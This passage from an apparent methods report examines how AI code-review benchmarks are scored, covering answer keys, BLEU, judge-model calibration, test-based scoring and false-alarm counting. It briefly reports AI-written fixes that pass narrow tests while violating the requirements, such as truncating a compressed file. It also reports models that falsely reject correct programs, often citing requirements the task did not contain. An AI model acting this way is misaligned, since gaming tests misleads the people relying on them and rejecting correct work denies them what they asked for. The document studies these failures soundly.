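A fairer method is to leave out a tool's unique findings when scoring that tool. To score A, the builder removes the 30 issues that only A had found, which leaves 70. A finds 34 of these, or 49%. To score B, the builder restores those 30 and removes the 20 that only B had found, which leaves 80. B finds 33 of these, or 41%.

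| Answer key used | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 issues | 58% | 49% |
| Without the 45 that A had found | 40% | 62% |
| Without the unique findings of the tool being scored | 49% | 41% |

Each tool is now scored against a key built without that tool's findings. In this example A is still ahead, so its lead does not depend entirely on the findings it added to the key. If the order had changed, the builder would have had good reason not to publish a ranking based on the full key.

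The method has its own bias because it gives a tool no credit for real faults that only that tool can find, although these may be the best reason to buy it. It also fails when two products use the same model, since many of one product's typical findings will appear in the other's reviews too. Those findings will no longer count as unique, so both products will keep their advantage. The builder can reduce this effect by treating all products that use the same model as a single contributor.

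All of this requires the key to record every reviewer that found each issue. Totals for each source, like those reported for ReviewBench, are not enough because they don't show how much the sources overlapped. Publishing the full record would let outsiders repeat the calculation for any tool.

Tools that arrive after the key is finished have the opposite problem, because none of their findings went into it. The builder should compare a new tool's recall on the full key with the other tools' recall after their unique findings have been removed. The new tool's comments may also include valid issues that the key lacks. The builder can judge those comments, add the valid issues to a new version of the key and rescore every tool, but scores from the old and new versions will not be comparable.

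Planted faults can help show how complete a pool is. A builder could add 20 known faults to copies of the pull requests before running the reviewers, then count how many the reviewers find between them. If they find only 12, the pool is probably missing many natural faults as well. Finding all 20 would be less informative, because the planted faults might have been easier to spot than natural ones.

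## Deciding whether a comment found a known issue

Once the answer key is finished, the builder needs a rule for deciding whether a tool's comment describes one of the issues in it. Reviewers can report the same bug with almost no words in common, and comments on the same line can be about different bugs. Builders have used four methods: comparing the wording, comparing the location, using a judge model, and having a coding agent change the code based on the review, then testing the result.

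### Shared wording

The oldest method scores how closely a tool's comment resembles the human one. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a review of the field, found that the most common measures for generated comments were exact matching, which gives credit only for identical text, and BLEU-4, which comes from machine translation. Guo and colleagues use BLEU-4 in CodeFuse-CR-Bench. With equal weights, the formula is:

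BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the tool's comment that also appear in the human one, p₂ is the share of two-word runs that do, and so on up to four-word runs. BP penalizes short comments. It equals 1 if the tool's comment is at least as long as the human one, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the number of words in the human comment and c is the number in the tool's.

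Suppose a human reviewer wrote "This crashes when the list is empty", and two tools made these comments:

| Tool's comment | Same bug? | BLEU-4, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| "An empty list raises an error here" | Yes | 0 |
| "This crashes when the list is long" | No | 81 |

BLEU-4 ranks the second comment, which is wrong, far above the first, which is right. The second differs from the human comment by one word, so its four shares are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4. The first has no two-word run in common with the human comment, so p₂ is zero, which makes the whole score zero.

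The same thing happened with the two comments on python-telegram-bot's keyboard check. The human reviewer and Codex both warned that the code looked inside the first row before confirming what the row was. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues scored the pair with four measures of similarity, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Runs of up to four words | 0.00 |
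| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order | 7.02 |
| chrF | Runs of up to six characters | 20.74 |
| Embedding similarity | Lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text | 54.59 |

The embedding score is the highest, but a score of 55 could mean the same bug or only the same topic. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* points out that nobody had a dataset for checking how well such scores work on review comments.

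BLEU also agrees poorly with human judgement. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) found only a weak correlation between BLEU and human scores. *CRScore* (2024) used several measures to rank review systems by the relevance of their comments. BLEU's ranking had a correlation of −0.3 with the human ranking, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, while a GPT judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.98.

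Wording scores remain popular because they are quick to calculate, even for thousands of comments. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022), which introduced CodeReviewer, acknowledges the problem by calling review comments "diverse and non-unique", and it also reports human ratings of the generated comments on a scale from 1 to 5. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) rejects BLEU partly because it assumes a single reference text, whereas one piece of code can have several faults and several valid comments. Khan and colleagues accept wording scores as a quick baseline but not as the main measure, and recommend collecting reviews from several experienced people for each case.

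### Same location

Location matching ignores a comment's wording and counts a match if its file and line numbers are the same as those in the answer key, or close enough. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues list AACR-Bench as a benchmark that scores reviews this way. The comparison takes as little compute as BLEU, but the builder has to record a precise location for every issue.

The builder also has to define "close enough". One dataset in the survey by Khan and colleagues uses intersection over union, which is the number of lines the two ranges share divided by the total number of lines they cover together. If the key gives lines 40 to 49 and the tool comments on line 45, the score is 1/10, even though the comment may be exactly right.

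A more serious problem is that a line can have more than one thing wrong with it. The faulty line in the keyboard check is long and calls the same function twice. A comment that the line was hard to read would match the location as well as Codex's warning about the crash did.

The opposite mistake is likely when a fault involves several places. For the invoice query that lacks a tenant check, one reviewer might comment on the query and another on the code that supplies the invoice number. An answer key that accepts only one location would wrongly reject one of these comments.

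Location therefore works better as an extra condition, as in Greptile's benchmark, than as the whole test. LangChain's ReviewBench requires the comment to describe the same underlying problem as the known issue, in the same code path (the sequence of steps the program follows). The comment can be on a different line, but a similar bug elsewhere in the program doesn't count.

### A judge model

A judge model can recognise that two differently worded comments describe the same bug. Builders use judge models for two jobs, which are giving a comment an overall score for qualities such as relevance and clarity, and deciding whether it identifies a particular issue in the key.

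Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, compared both automatic methods with human judgement. Their benchmark, MCR-Bench, has 2,269 tasks in which the author and reviewers go through several rounds of changes. Four senior developers examined a tenth of the AI-generated comments and recorded which known defects each one had found. Zheng and colleagues measured how well each method agreed with the developers, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

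| Method | Agreement with developers |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.27 |
| Judge scores overall quality | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| Judge looks for a specific defect | 0.67 to 0.73 |

The ranges come from using three different judge models. The comparison favours the last method because the developers were also looking for specific defects. A clear, relevant comment about another fault deserves a high quality score but no credit for finding the known defect, so an overall quality score can't replace matching when a builder calculates recall.

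Matching usually begins with extraction, in which a model splits each review into separate findings. Extraction is needed because one comment can contain several findings, and some tools put all of theirs into a single summary. In the live half of Martian's benchmark, the model is instructed to skip praise and general summaries and to record each suggestion's category, location and severity.

The harness then merges duplicate findings. Suppose a tool reports four problems, two of which are in the key, and repeats all four in its summary. If each entry in the key can match only one finding, only 2 of the 8 findings count as correct, and precision is 25%. Merging the duplicates leaves 4 findings, which raises precision to 50%. Martian added this step so that tools would not be penalized for mentioning a problem both beside the code and in a summary.

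For its fixed set of 50 pull requests, Martian gives the judge one finding and one entry from the answer key and asks, "do these describe the same underlying issue?" It tells the judge to ignore differences in wording. Rules about partial matches vary. In Martian's live half, a suggestion that catches part of a real problem counts as correct, which produces higher scores than requiring the whole problem would.

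Using a judge model costs more than counting words, but much less than paying a person. On c-CRAB, Claude Code wrote about seven comments for each of the 184 pull requests, and the answer key averages 1.27 issues per pull request. Comparing every comment with every issue on the same pull request would take roughly 1,700 judge calls for this one tool. Giving the judge the whole review and the whole key at once takes fewer calls, but the judge could then miss a match in the longer text.

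Zhang, Ruan and colleagues describe what they consider a mistake by a judge model. A pull request in PostHog, a product for analysing how people use software, added a field for a list of column names, with a limit of 200 characters. A human reviewer asked for a TextField, which has no such limit, because someone might enter three 60-character names and run out of space. Claude Code also flagged the limit, but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. The judge model marked the two comments as raising the same concern. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues argue that only the human reviewer's suggestion solved the underlying problem.

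### Checking the judge against people

Finding out how often a judge model is wrong requires comparing its decisions with those of people who have examined the same comments. Khan and colleagues found that most code-review benchmarks that use a judge model do not report how well its scores correlate with expert opinion. They want benchmarks to be accepted only if they include this kind of calibration. They recommend calibrating on cases that the builder did not use to develop the judge's instructions, and reporting the number of human evaluators, their expertise, how closely they agreed and the rules they followed.

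Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues provide one of the more detailed checks of an AI judge. In the live half of Martian's benchmark, a small model, GPT-5 Nano, decides whether an AI reviewer's suggestion matches something the developer later fixed. Experts repeated 125 of these decisions without seeing GPT-5 Nano's answers.

| Experts' decision | Judge found a match | Judge found no match |
|---|---|---|
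| Match | 46 | 9 |
| No match | 7 | 49 |
| Uncertain | 9 | 5 |

The judge agreed with the experts on 95 of the 111 decisions they were sure about (85.6%), with a kappa of 0.71. Counting the 14 uncertain cases as disagreements would lower agreement to 76%. To predict how the judge affects a tool's score, the builder also needs the share of real matches the judge recognises, here 46 of 55 (84%), and the share of non-matches it wrongly accepts, here 7 of 56 (12.5%). These rates are approximate for the benchmark as a whole because the sample contained almost equal numbers of the judge's matches and non-matches.

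If s is the first rate and f the second, then:

measured recall = s × true recall + f × (1 − true recall)

Suppose a judge with these rates scores two tools, one that found 30% of the known issues and another that found 60%. Their measured recall would be about 34% and 55%. The judge's mistakes raise the weaker tool's score and lower the stronger one's, shrinking the gap from 30 percentage points to about 21. A builder who knows both rates can reverse the calculation, but only if the rates are similar for every tool. If the judge recognizes matches more reliably in comments written in one product's style, a single correction won't remove that product's advantage.

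The Martian study gives little support for checking only the decisions where the judge's stated confidence was low, although doing so would save time. Agreement was 84.6% when confidence was low, 81.0% when it was moderate and 89.5% when it was high. Disagreements were also more common on short changes than on longer ones, with 8 in 28 decisions on changes of up to 100 lines and 3 in 43 on changes of 251 to 399 lines. The groups are small, but the results are a reason to check decisions across all confidence levels and change lengths rather than only those that look difficult.

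The experts checked only the matching. They received suggestions and fixes that a model had already extracted, so they could not catch problems the extraction had missed. Another experiment suggests that extraction matters. Three judge models from different companies agreed closely when they matched the same extracted lists (kappa of 0.86). When each model also did its own extraction, their scores for individual pull requests correlated at 0.69 to 0.81. The two statistics measure different things, so the exact difference between them means little, but a builder should have people check a sample of the extraction too.

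A high agreement rate can also overstate how well a judge recognises known issues. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) used a judge to decide whether AI-written security reports explained known vulnerabilities. Two security researchers independently labelled 50 findings and agreed on all of them, and the judge agreed with them on 48 (96%). But the 912 findings from five tools matched vulnerabilities only 122 times, so most findings in the sample were probably non-matches, and a judge that rejected everything might have reached about 87%. Both of the judge's mistakes were real matches that it rejected, and the sample may have contained only about seven real matches.

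Liu and Böhme also hand-checked every match the judge had accepted and found one error. They could not check all the rejected findings, so their recall figures are more likely to be too low than too high. Their own tool explained 39 of the 50 vulnerabilities, a recall of 78%, but they later found that the judge had wrongly rejected the tool's reports on two others, which would have raised recall to 82%.

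The choice of statistic can also change how strong the agreement looks. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), a judge and human annotators rated the clarity of review comments. Their agreement was 0.64 by ordinary kappa but 0.97 by a weighted version that treats a difference of one point as minor. Both figures are correct, but comparing the 0.97 with an ordinary kappa from another benchmark would be misleading. Weighting makes no difference for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a comment matches an issue.

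Agreement also depends on how hard the cases are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examines judges from three earlier studies of software tasks and groups the cases by how much the human raters agreed. A benchmark builder could group review comments the same way. If a judge does well only when the match is obvious, its overall agreement will be a poor guide to how it handles borderline cases, which may decide how two similar tools rank.

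### Blinding and the choice of judge

A judge should not know which tool wrote a comment. Jai recommends this for both human and AI judges, because a judge who knows which results come from the benchmark maker's tool may favour them. Removing the product's name may not be enough, since some tools use recognisable headings or severity labels. Extraction helps if it rewrites all findings in one format, and the harness can also present them in random order.

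A judge can be biased even when comments are anonymous. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises research showing that language models may prefer an answer because of its position, length or resemblance to their own writing. When they judge code, superficial features unrelated to correctness can change their verdict. Vendors may also learn to write comments that a particular judge tends to favour.

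Liu and Böhme tried to avoid self-preference by using GPT-5.4 to judge tools that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Finding a separate judge is harder in a ranking of commercial products, which may include tools built on models from every leading company. Martian has used three judges for its fixed set, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and stores their results separately because different judges can give different scores. If two tools change places when the judge changes, the benchmark does not support ranking one above the other. Agreement among judges is still weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can make the same mistakes.

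### Running tests after someone acts on the review

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues built c-CRAB, which turns human review comments into test programs, to avoid judging a tool's comments at all.

They made the tests in four stages:

1. Two people labelled 100 review comments according to whether each raised a specific, verifiable issue. The builders used these labels to refine the instructions for GPT-5.2, which filtered the remaining comments.
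2. The builders set up a working copy of each project with the right versions of the other software it needs. When a project's own records were too vague, an AI agent worked out the versions.
3. GPT-5.2 read each comment, together with the code before and after the author dealt with it, and wrote a test. The test had to fail on the old code and pass on the new code. The model had up to three attempts and saw the error messages from failed ones.
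4. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, revised the old code using the human comment but without seeing the test. The builders kept the test only if the revised code passed it.

| After this stage | Pull requests | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 671 | 1,313 |
| Filtering comments | 410 | 595 |
| Setting up the projects | 410 | 595 |
| Writing tests | 339 | 481 |
| Checking with the coding agent | 184 | 234 |

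To score a tool, the harness gives the same coding agent the original code and that tool's review, then runs the tests on the revised version.

In the keyboard case, the test calls the checking function with `[1]` and requires it to return False instead of crashing. The agent used Codex's comment to write a version that passed, so Codex received full credit despite a BLEU score of zero.

| Reviewer | Comments | Tests that run the code (42) | Tests that inspect the code (192) | All tests |
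|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 1,344 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |
| Human comments | 234 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For 97 of the tests (41.5%), at least one of the four tools passed. The tools did best on functional correctness and robustness, such as handling unusual inputs, and worst on documentation and design. On maintainability, pass rates ranged from 7.9% to 27.0%. Many of the maintainability comments depended on a project's own conventions. For example, a reviewer on a Lightning AI project asked for `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` instead of `IS_COLAB` to match the existing code.

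This method takes the most work. Only 18% of the original comments became usable tests, every project needs an environment to run its code, and each new tool requires another 184 revisions by a coding agent. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) uses a variant that needs less work, in which a model revises the code in response to a comment and the harness checks whether the result exactly matches the human author's revision. This avoids running tests, but it rejects any correct fix that differs from the author's.

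### How objective the tests are

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues describe their tests as "objective evaluation oracles". The tests' verdict on a given piece of code is repeatable, which is an advantage over a judge model. The overall score is less objective, because it also depends on how one language model wrote the test and how another revised the code.

As the table shows, 192 of the 234 tests (82%) inspect the source code instead of checking what the program does. Some changes that reviewers ask for, such as a clearer name, don't affect what the program does, so a test for them has to inspect the code. But a test that searches for particular text can reject a different solution that is just as good.

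Claude Code's lead over Codex and PR-Agent comes entirely from the tests that inspect the code, of which it passed 59, PR-Agent 38 and Codex 31. Each tool passed 16 of the 42 tests that run the code. The overall score is therefore no evidence that Claude Code is better at finding functional bugs, though 42 tests are too few to prove that the three tools are equally good at it.

To check the quality of the tests, the builders had two people judge whether each of 50 tests captured the reviewer's concern. The two agreed on 84% of them, but this agreement rate does not establish that 84% of the tests were faithful. Where they disagreed, some tests covered only part of the comment and others were tied too closely to a particular solution.

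One likely cause is that GPT-5.2 could see the author's solution when it wrote the tests. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *TESTJACK* that tests written from a reference solution can require its incidental choices. They write tests from the stated requirements, use the reference solution only to confirm that the tests are valid, and have a second agent reject any test that requires something the task did not. A benchmark builder could do the same for review comments by withholding the author's fix until the test is written.

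A fix can also pass a test and be incomplete. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 AI-written solutions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks and found that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. In one case, the test checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another, so the model cut off the end of the file, which corrupted it. The same rate may not apply to c-CRAB, because the study concerned agents trying to solve coding tasks and c-CRAB's agent never sees the tests. But a narrow test can give a review tool credit for advice that solves only part of the problem.

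The human score is 100% because of how the builders chose the cases. They discarded every test that the agent could not pass when guided by the human comment. Of the 481 tests before this stage, the agent passed 234 (49%) with that guidance. In the other cases, the comment may have been too vague, the test too narrow, or the agent unable to make the change. The builders removed the failures for human comments but not for the tools, so the gap between 32.1% and 100% is not a fair measure of how much better people are at review.

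The stage is meant to keep a tool from losing marks when the agent cannot fix a problem even with the original reviewer's comment. But it doesn't prevent the opposite error, in which the agent fixes a problem that the tool never identified. A comment such as "validate this input more carefully" might lead a strong agent to find the keyboard bug by itself. As coding agents improve, vague reviews will earn more credit. A builder can estimate the effect by giving the agent an empty review and counting how many tests pass. Repeated runs would also show how much the score varies by chance, since the coding agent is a language model and may revise the same code differently each time.

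### When the judge and the test disagree

The PostHog case shows why a benchmark may need both methods. The judge accepted the two comments as the same concern, but the test failed because it searches the code for `TextField`, and Claude Code's review had led the agent to raise the limit instead.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues treat this as a success for the test, but the case is less clear. In Django, the web framework PostHog uses, the 200-character limit in the code they print applies to each name in the list, so the human reviewer's three 60-character names would have fitted. Claude Code's warning about a single very long name described the problem more accurately, but the reviewer's solution was more thorough because it removed the limit altogether.

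Claude Code found the restriction but did not recommend the change the reviewer wanted. The judge's decision to give it credit is therefore reasonable if the benchmark measures how many issues a tool detects, but failing it is reasonable if the benchmark measures how well a tool's advice reproduces human fixes. A builder can report the two scores separately and have a person examine the cases where they conflict. In this case, the person would have to decide whether a limit of 400 characters was good enough for PostHog, and correct the test if it was.

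## Counting false alarms

A finding that matches nothing in the answer key may be a false alarm or a real fault that nobody had recorded. Benchmarks treat these findings differently, and the choice of rule can triple a tool's measured precision. False alarms waste time because someone has to check each one. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), curl, a widely used program for transferring data, permanently closed its reward scheme for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

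### Precision when the key is incomplete

Suppose a tool makes eight findings on a pull request, and the answer key lists three issues. Two of the findings match issues in the key, four describe real faults that the key lacks, and two are wrong.

| Rule for the 6 unmatched findings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All count as false alarms | 2/8 = 25% | 2/3 = 67% | 36% |
| Someone judges whether each is valid | 6/8 = 75% | 2/3 = 67% | 71% |

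The second F1 combines a precision that counts the 4 unlisted faults as correct with a recall that ignores them. Adding those faults to the key would raise recall to 6/7 and F1 to 80%, but more than half of the key would then come from the tool being scored. A builder can avoid both problems by reporting precision and recall separately and saving the 4 faults for the next version of the key.

The first rule rewards a tool for reporting only the faults listed in the key. If the tool in the example had left out the 4 real but unlisted faults, its precision would have risen from 25% to 50%. The second rule removes the penalty for reporting unlisted faults but rewards padding. With 12 more comments that were true but trivial, precision would rise from 75% to 90%, and the developer would have 20 comments to read instead of 8. Padding can raise CR-Bench's usefulness rate in the same way. Whoever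 judges validity therefore has to decide whether a comment is worth raising as well as whether it is true.

This problem affects the 50 pull requests that Greptile collected. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues conclude that the incomplete key makes the tools' precision look too low and their recall too high. The key lacks 41 groups of shared concerns, equal to about 30% of its size. The conclusion about precision is sound if many of those concerns are real, but the one about recall is less certain. Adding an issue to the key gives every tool one more issue to find, but it also credits the tools that had already reported it. In the example above, recall would go up.

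Some researchers openly accept the first rule. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on planted errors and counts a correct report of an older defect as a false alarm. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) doesn't report precision, because a comment outside its reference list may still be valid. That avoids a misleading number, but readers can't tell whether a system found more of the known issues by reviewing better or by writing more comments.

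A vendor can also raise precision by deleting findings. Suppose a filter deletes both wrong findings in the example and 2 of the 6 real ones. Precision under the second rule rises from 75% to 100%, but that figure doesn't show that 2 real faults were lost. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) therefore argues that a precision score means little unless the error rate of the deletions is reported with it.

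### Judging the unmatched findings

Judging validity separately requires defining "valid", and the definition can change the result as much as the choice of rule can. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues asked experts to rate 150 comments from 11 AI reviewers. The experts saw each comment and the whole pull request, but not how the developer had responded.

| What the experts were rating | Share of the 150 comments |
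|---|---|
| Accurate without qualification | 24.0% |
| Identifies an issue that was real at the time of review | 60.7% |
| Useful overall (at least 3 out of 5) | 71.3% |
| Relevant to the pull request | 92.0% |
| Specific enough to act on | 98.7% |

A benchmark could defensibly base precision on any of the first three rows. Most of the gap between the first two arose because the experts saw the final version of each pull request. They often called a comment only partly accurate because a later commit had already fixed the problem. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues moved 55 such comments into the "real issue" group based on the experts' written explanations. A builder can avoid the need for this correction by showing the experts the version of the code that the tool reviewed.

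Agreement among AI models doesn't prove that a finding is real. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some told to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. When someone can test a reported fault by running the code, the result should count for more than any amount of agreement among models.

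People also make scoring mistakes. *We Fixed the Scorer First* reports that its original hand-scoring recorded six claims across four runs whose answers were empty. Including a few empty reviews among the real ones is an easy way to catch this kind of error.

### SWR-Bench and its clean changes

Another way to count false alarms is to run the tool on clean changes, where any problem it reports is a false alarm. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) relies on this method more than any other benchmark does. It uses 500 pull requests with known issues and 500 without.

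They started with every past pull request from the 12 Python projects in SWE-bench. They removed those without review comments, those with more than 10 commits, and those whose history the author had rewritten, which left 21,350. The first filter is important for the clean changes because comments show that a reviewer gave the pull request at least some attention. Without them, it may have gone unread.

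Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the discussion and commit messages for each pull request and listed the changes that reviewers had asked for and authors had made. Zeng and colleagues ran it three times and kept a pull request only if all three lists agreed. Pull requests with at least one requested change went into one group, and those with none became candidates for the clean group.

Code can have faults that reviewers don't mention, so Zeng and colleagues also traced later bug fixes with the SZZ algorithm and removed any pull request with a fault that its reviewers had apparently missed.

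Zeng and colleagues then matched the two groups by sampling the clean changes so that their size and similar properties followed the same distribution as in the other group. If clean changes were usually shorter, a tool could score well by objecting to every long change.

| Average per pull request | With issues | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 4.05 | 3.25 |
| Files changed | 6.29 | 6.85 |
| Lines added | 123.64 | 112.60 |
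| Lines removed | 60.69 | 67.22 |
| Known issues | 1.90 | 0 |

About 3,500 pull requests remained. Five graduate students with at least two years of development experience checked 2,000 of them, half from each group. Two students examined each pull request independently. Their agreement was respectable, with a kappa of 0.66, but there were still many disagreements, which the pairs settled by discussion. Zeng and colleagues drew the final 1,000 at random from the verified set.

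To score each review, Gemini 2.5 Flash split it into separate findings and matched them to the known issues. On 100 reviews, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, both between the judge models and three human experts and among the experts. A full evaluation cost about $1.57 in judge calls.

The systems in the main comparison used models from the first half of 2025, so their scores are now historical. Five of them ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro:

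| System | How it reviews | False alarms per pull request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-Review | Detailed instructions and a fixed report format | 1.10 | 16.7% | 23.2% | 19.4% |
| SWR-Agent | An agent explores the code base | 1.62 | 9.9% | 19.1% | 13.1% |
| LLM-Review | One simple prompt | 2.28 | 8.0% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| CR-Agent | Two agents debate | 2.18 | 7.0% | 17.6% | 10.0% |
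| Hybrid-Review | Adds warnings from rule-based checkers | 6.42 | 2.8% | 20.4% | 5.0% |

The best F1 from a single review was 19.4%. Running Gemini 2.5 Flash ten times and merging the reviews raised the best F1 to 21.9%, mainly by increasing recall.

All five systems found roughly a fifth of the issues, but the one with the most false alarms produced almost six times as many as the one with the fewest. All five used the same model, so the difference came from the instructions and software around it. A benchmark that measured only recall would have given these systems similar scores and left out the difference in false alarms, which would matter most to users.

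The benchmark's design also partly explains the low precision. Across the 1,000 pull requests, PR-Review made about 1,320 findings, of which about 220 found a known issue. If it commented equally often on the clean half and the half with known issues, 660 of its findings were on clean changes, where none could be correct. Its precision on the other half would then be 33%, twice the reported figure. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know how many of the cases are clean to interpret a precision score.

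### Whether a change can be known to be clean

Zeng and colleagues treat any comment on a clean change as a false alarm "by definition". This makes the count simple and repeatable, but it assumes that the reviewers and the bug tracing together found everything worth mentioning.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that SZZ misses some bugs and wrongly links others. The SZZBench experiments showed that tracing is worst at finding bugs caused by something the author left out, so a change with a missing check could easily pass the filter as clean. Tracing also finds a bug only if somebody has fixed it. The clean half of SWR-Bench therefore has no known serious faults, but it may have minor or undiscovered ones. A reviewer that found a bug nobody had noticed since the merge would lose marks for it.

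Passing tests doesn't show that an objection is a false alarm either, because the tests may never exercise the faulty behaviour. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) followed up 20 cases in which an AI reviewer had objected to code that passed a hidden set of tests. In two cases, the objection led to an input on which the code and a reference solution gave different answers. In nine they gave the same answer, and the other nine objections led to no usable input. The two differences don't prove that the objections were right, since the specification might allow both answers, and agreement on one input doesn't prove an objection wrong.

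*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviewers for scientific papers, uses a better rule. It gave the reviewers 15 supposedly clean papers from each of two fields, then had a panel judge every problem they reported. It counted a report as a false alarm only if the panel found it clearly false, and kept ambiguous reports separate. On the 15 machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with its ordinary instructions reported 131 problems, and the panel judged 12 of them clearly false. The SWR-Bench rule, which presumes that the material is clean, would have counted all 131 as false alarms. The gap could be smaller for code, because published papers may contain more debatable points than merged code does.

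The share of reports that are false can rise even as the number of false alarms falls. In the same study, more structured instructions cut GPT-5.5's reports on those papers from 131 to 69 and its false alarms from 12 to 9, but the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%. Most of the reports that disappeared had been reasonable. A developer who wants fewer interruptions might still prefer the structured instructions. A code-review benchmark should therefore give both the number of false alarms per clean change and the share of comments that are false.

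### Matched correct and faulty programs

Using short programs with written requirements should avoid most of this uncertainty. For each task, the builder takes a correct program and a faulty one and asks a model whether each meets the requirement. Rejecting the correct program is a false alarm (a "false rejection"), and accepting the faulty one is a missed bug.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) used 737 such pairs from three collections of programming exercises: HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. It gave five models three versions of the instructions. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

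The models often rejected correct programs, and usually did so more often when they also had to explain their verdict and supply a fix. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs (26.2%) when it gave only a verdict and 120 (73.2%) when it also had to explain and fix the code. The number of bugs it missed fell from four to zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash's false rejection rate rose much less, from 25.6% to 34.1%. Jin and Chen call this tendency overcorrection. They sorted 4,190 false rejections by the reason given. In 48%, the model claimed a logic error, often without an example that would expose it. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement that the task did not contain.

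In November 2026, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* repeated the experiment with six newer models and checked the labels. MBPP's tests defined a checking function but never called it, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 different tasks, so one wrong label could count against a model several times. Eight MBPP programs labelled correct failed stronger tests, and those eight appeared 46 times in all.

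Some of the faulty programs were mislabelled too. More than half of the distinct faulty programs in MBPP did not compile, mostly because of indentation, which the instructions told the models to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them were identical to an apparently correct solution. A model that followed its instructions and accepted one of these would have been marked wrong.

After removing the labels that conflicted with stronger tests, the replication examined every remaining "correct" program that a model had rejected when asked to explain and fix. Many of the rejections were right. This search and related checks found 79 programs that had passed the first audit but failed on valid inputs. In one task, the program must find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The "correct" solution returned 6 for an input of 7, although 6! (720) is not divisible by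 7. The example printed in the task had a similar mistake.

| Programs and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, five models | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, after the label audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, after checking disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

On the corrected labels, the models missed 1.0% of bugs when asked for only a verdict and 0.8% when also asked for an explanation and fix. Asking for the explanation and fix still increased false rejections, as Jin and Chen found, but the effect was far smaller than they reported.

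The largest drop in the table came with the newer models, although the experiment's settings and other details changed at the same time. The remaining false rejections fell by roughly three-quarters after the labels were corrected, but not all of that reduction is due to the labels, because the last two rows also include Java programs and use slightly different scoring.

The final rates may be a little too low. The search concentrated on programs that a model had rejected, so it probably missed some defective programs that the model had accepted, and these still count as correct. The rates also depend on which faults deserve an objection. Twenty-nine of the programs removed as defective fail only at a numeric limit, for example when an integer becomes too large for its type. Counting them as correct raises the two rates to 5.0% and 8.7%. A reviewer of banking software would probably want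 to hear about such a limit, but the author of a small script might not.

Checking where a reviewer disagrees with a label can help a builder find wrong labels. In 82 false rejections, the model's corrected program and the program labelled correct gave different outputs on some automatically generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases, and it supported the model's version in 57 of the 64 and the labelled solution in only 2. A builder could run this comparison before publishing the benchmark and have people examine the programs where the two versions differ.

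Letting a reviewer run code does not by itself prevent false alarms. The replication also gave the HumanEval programs to Codex, running on GPT-6.2 Astra with permission to use Python. Codex caught all 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones (18.2%). These counts predate the last round of label corrections. Codex ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of them it tested only its own rewrite of the program, so a successful run showed that the rewrite worked but not that the original was faulty.

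### False alarms on hardware code

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) used the same paired design for Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules. In 97 of them, the fault is a real mistake by an AI code generator, and in the other 17, an engineer inserted it. The reviewer sees the specification and one module but cannot simulate the module.

Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected varied enormously:

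| Model | Correct modules rejected | Faulty modules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
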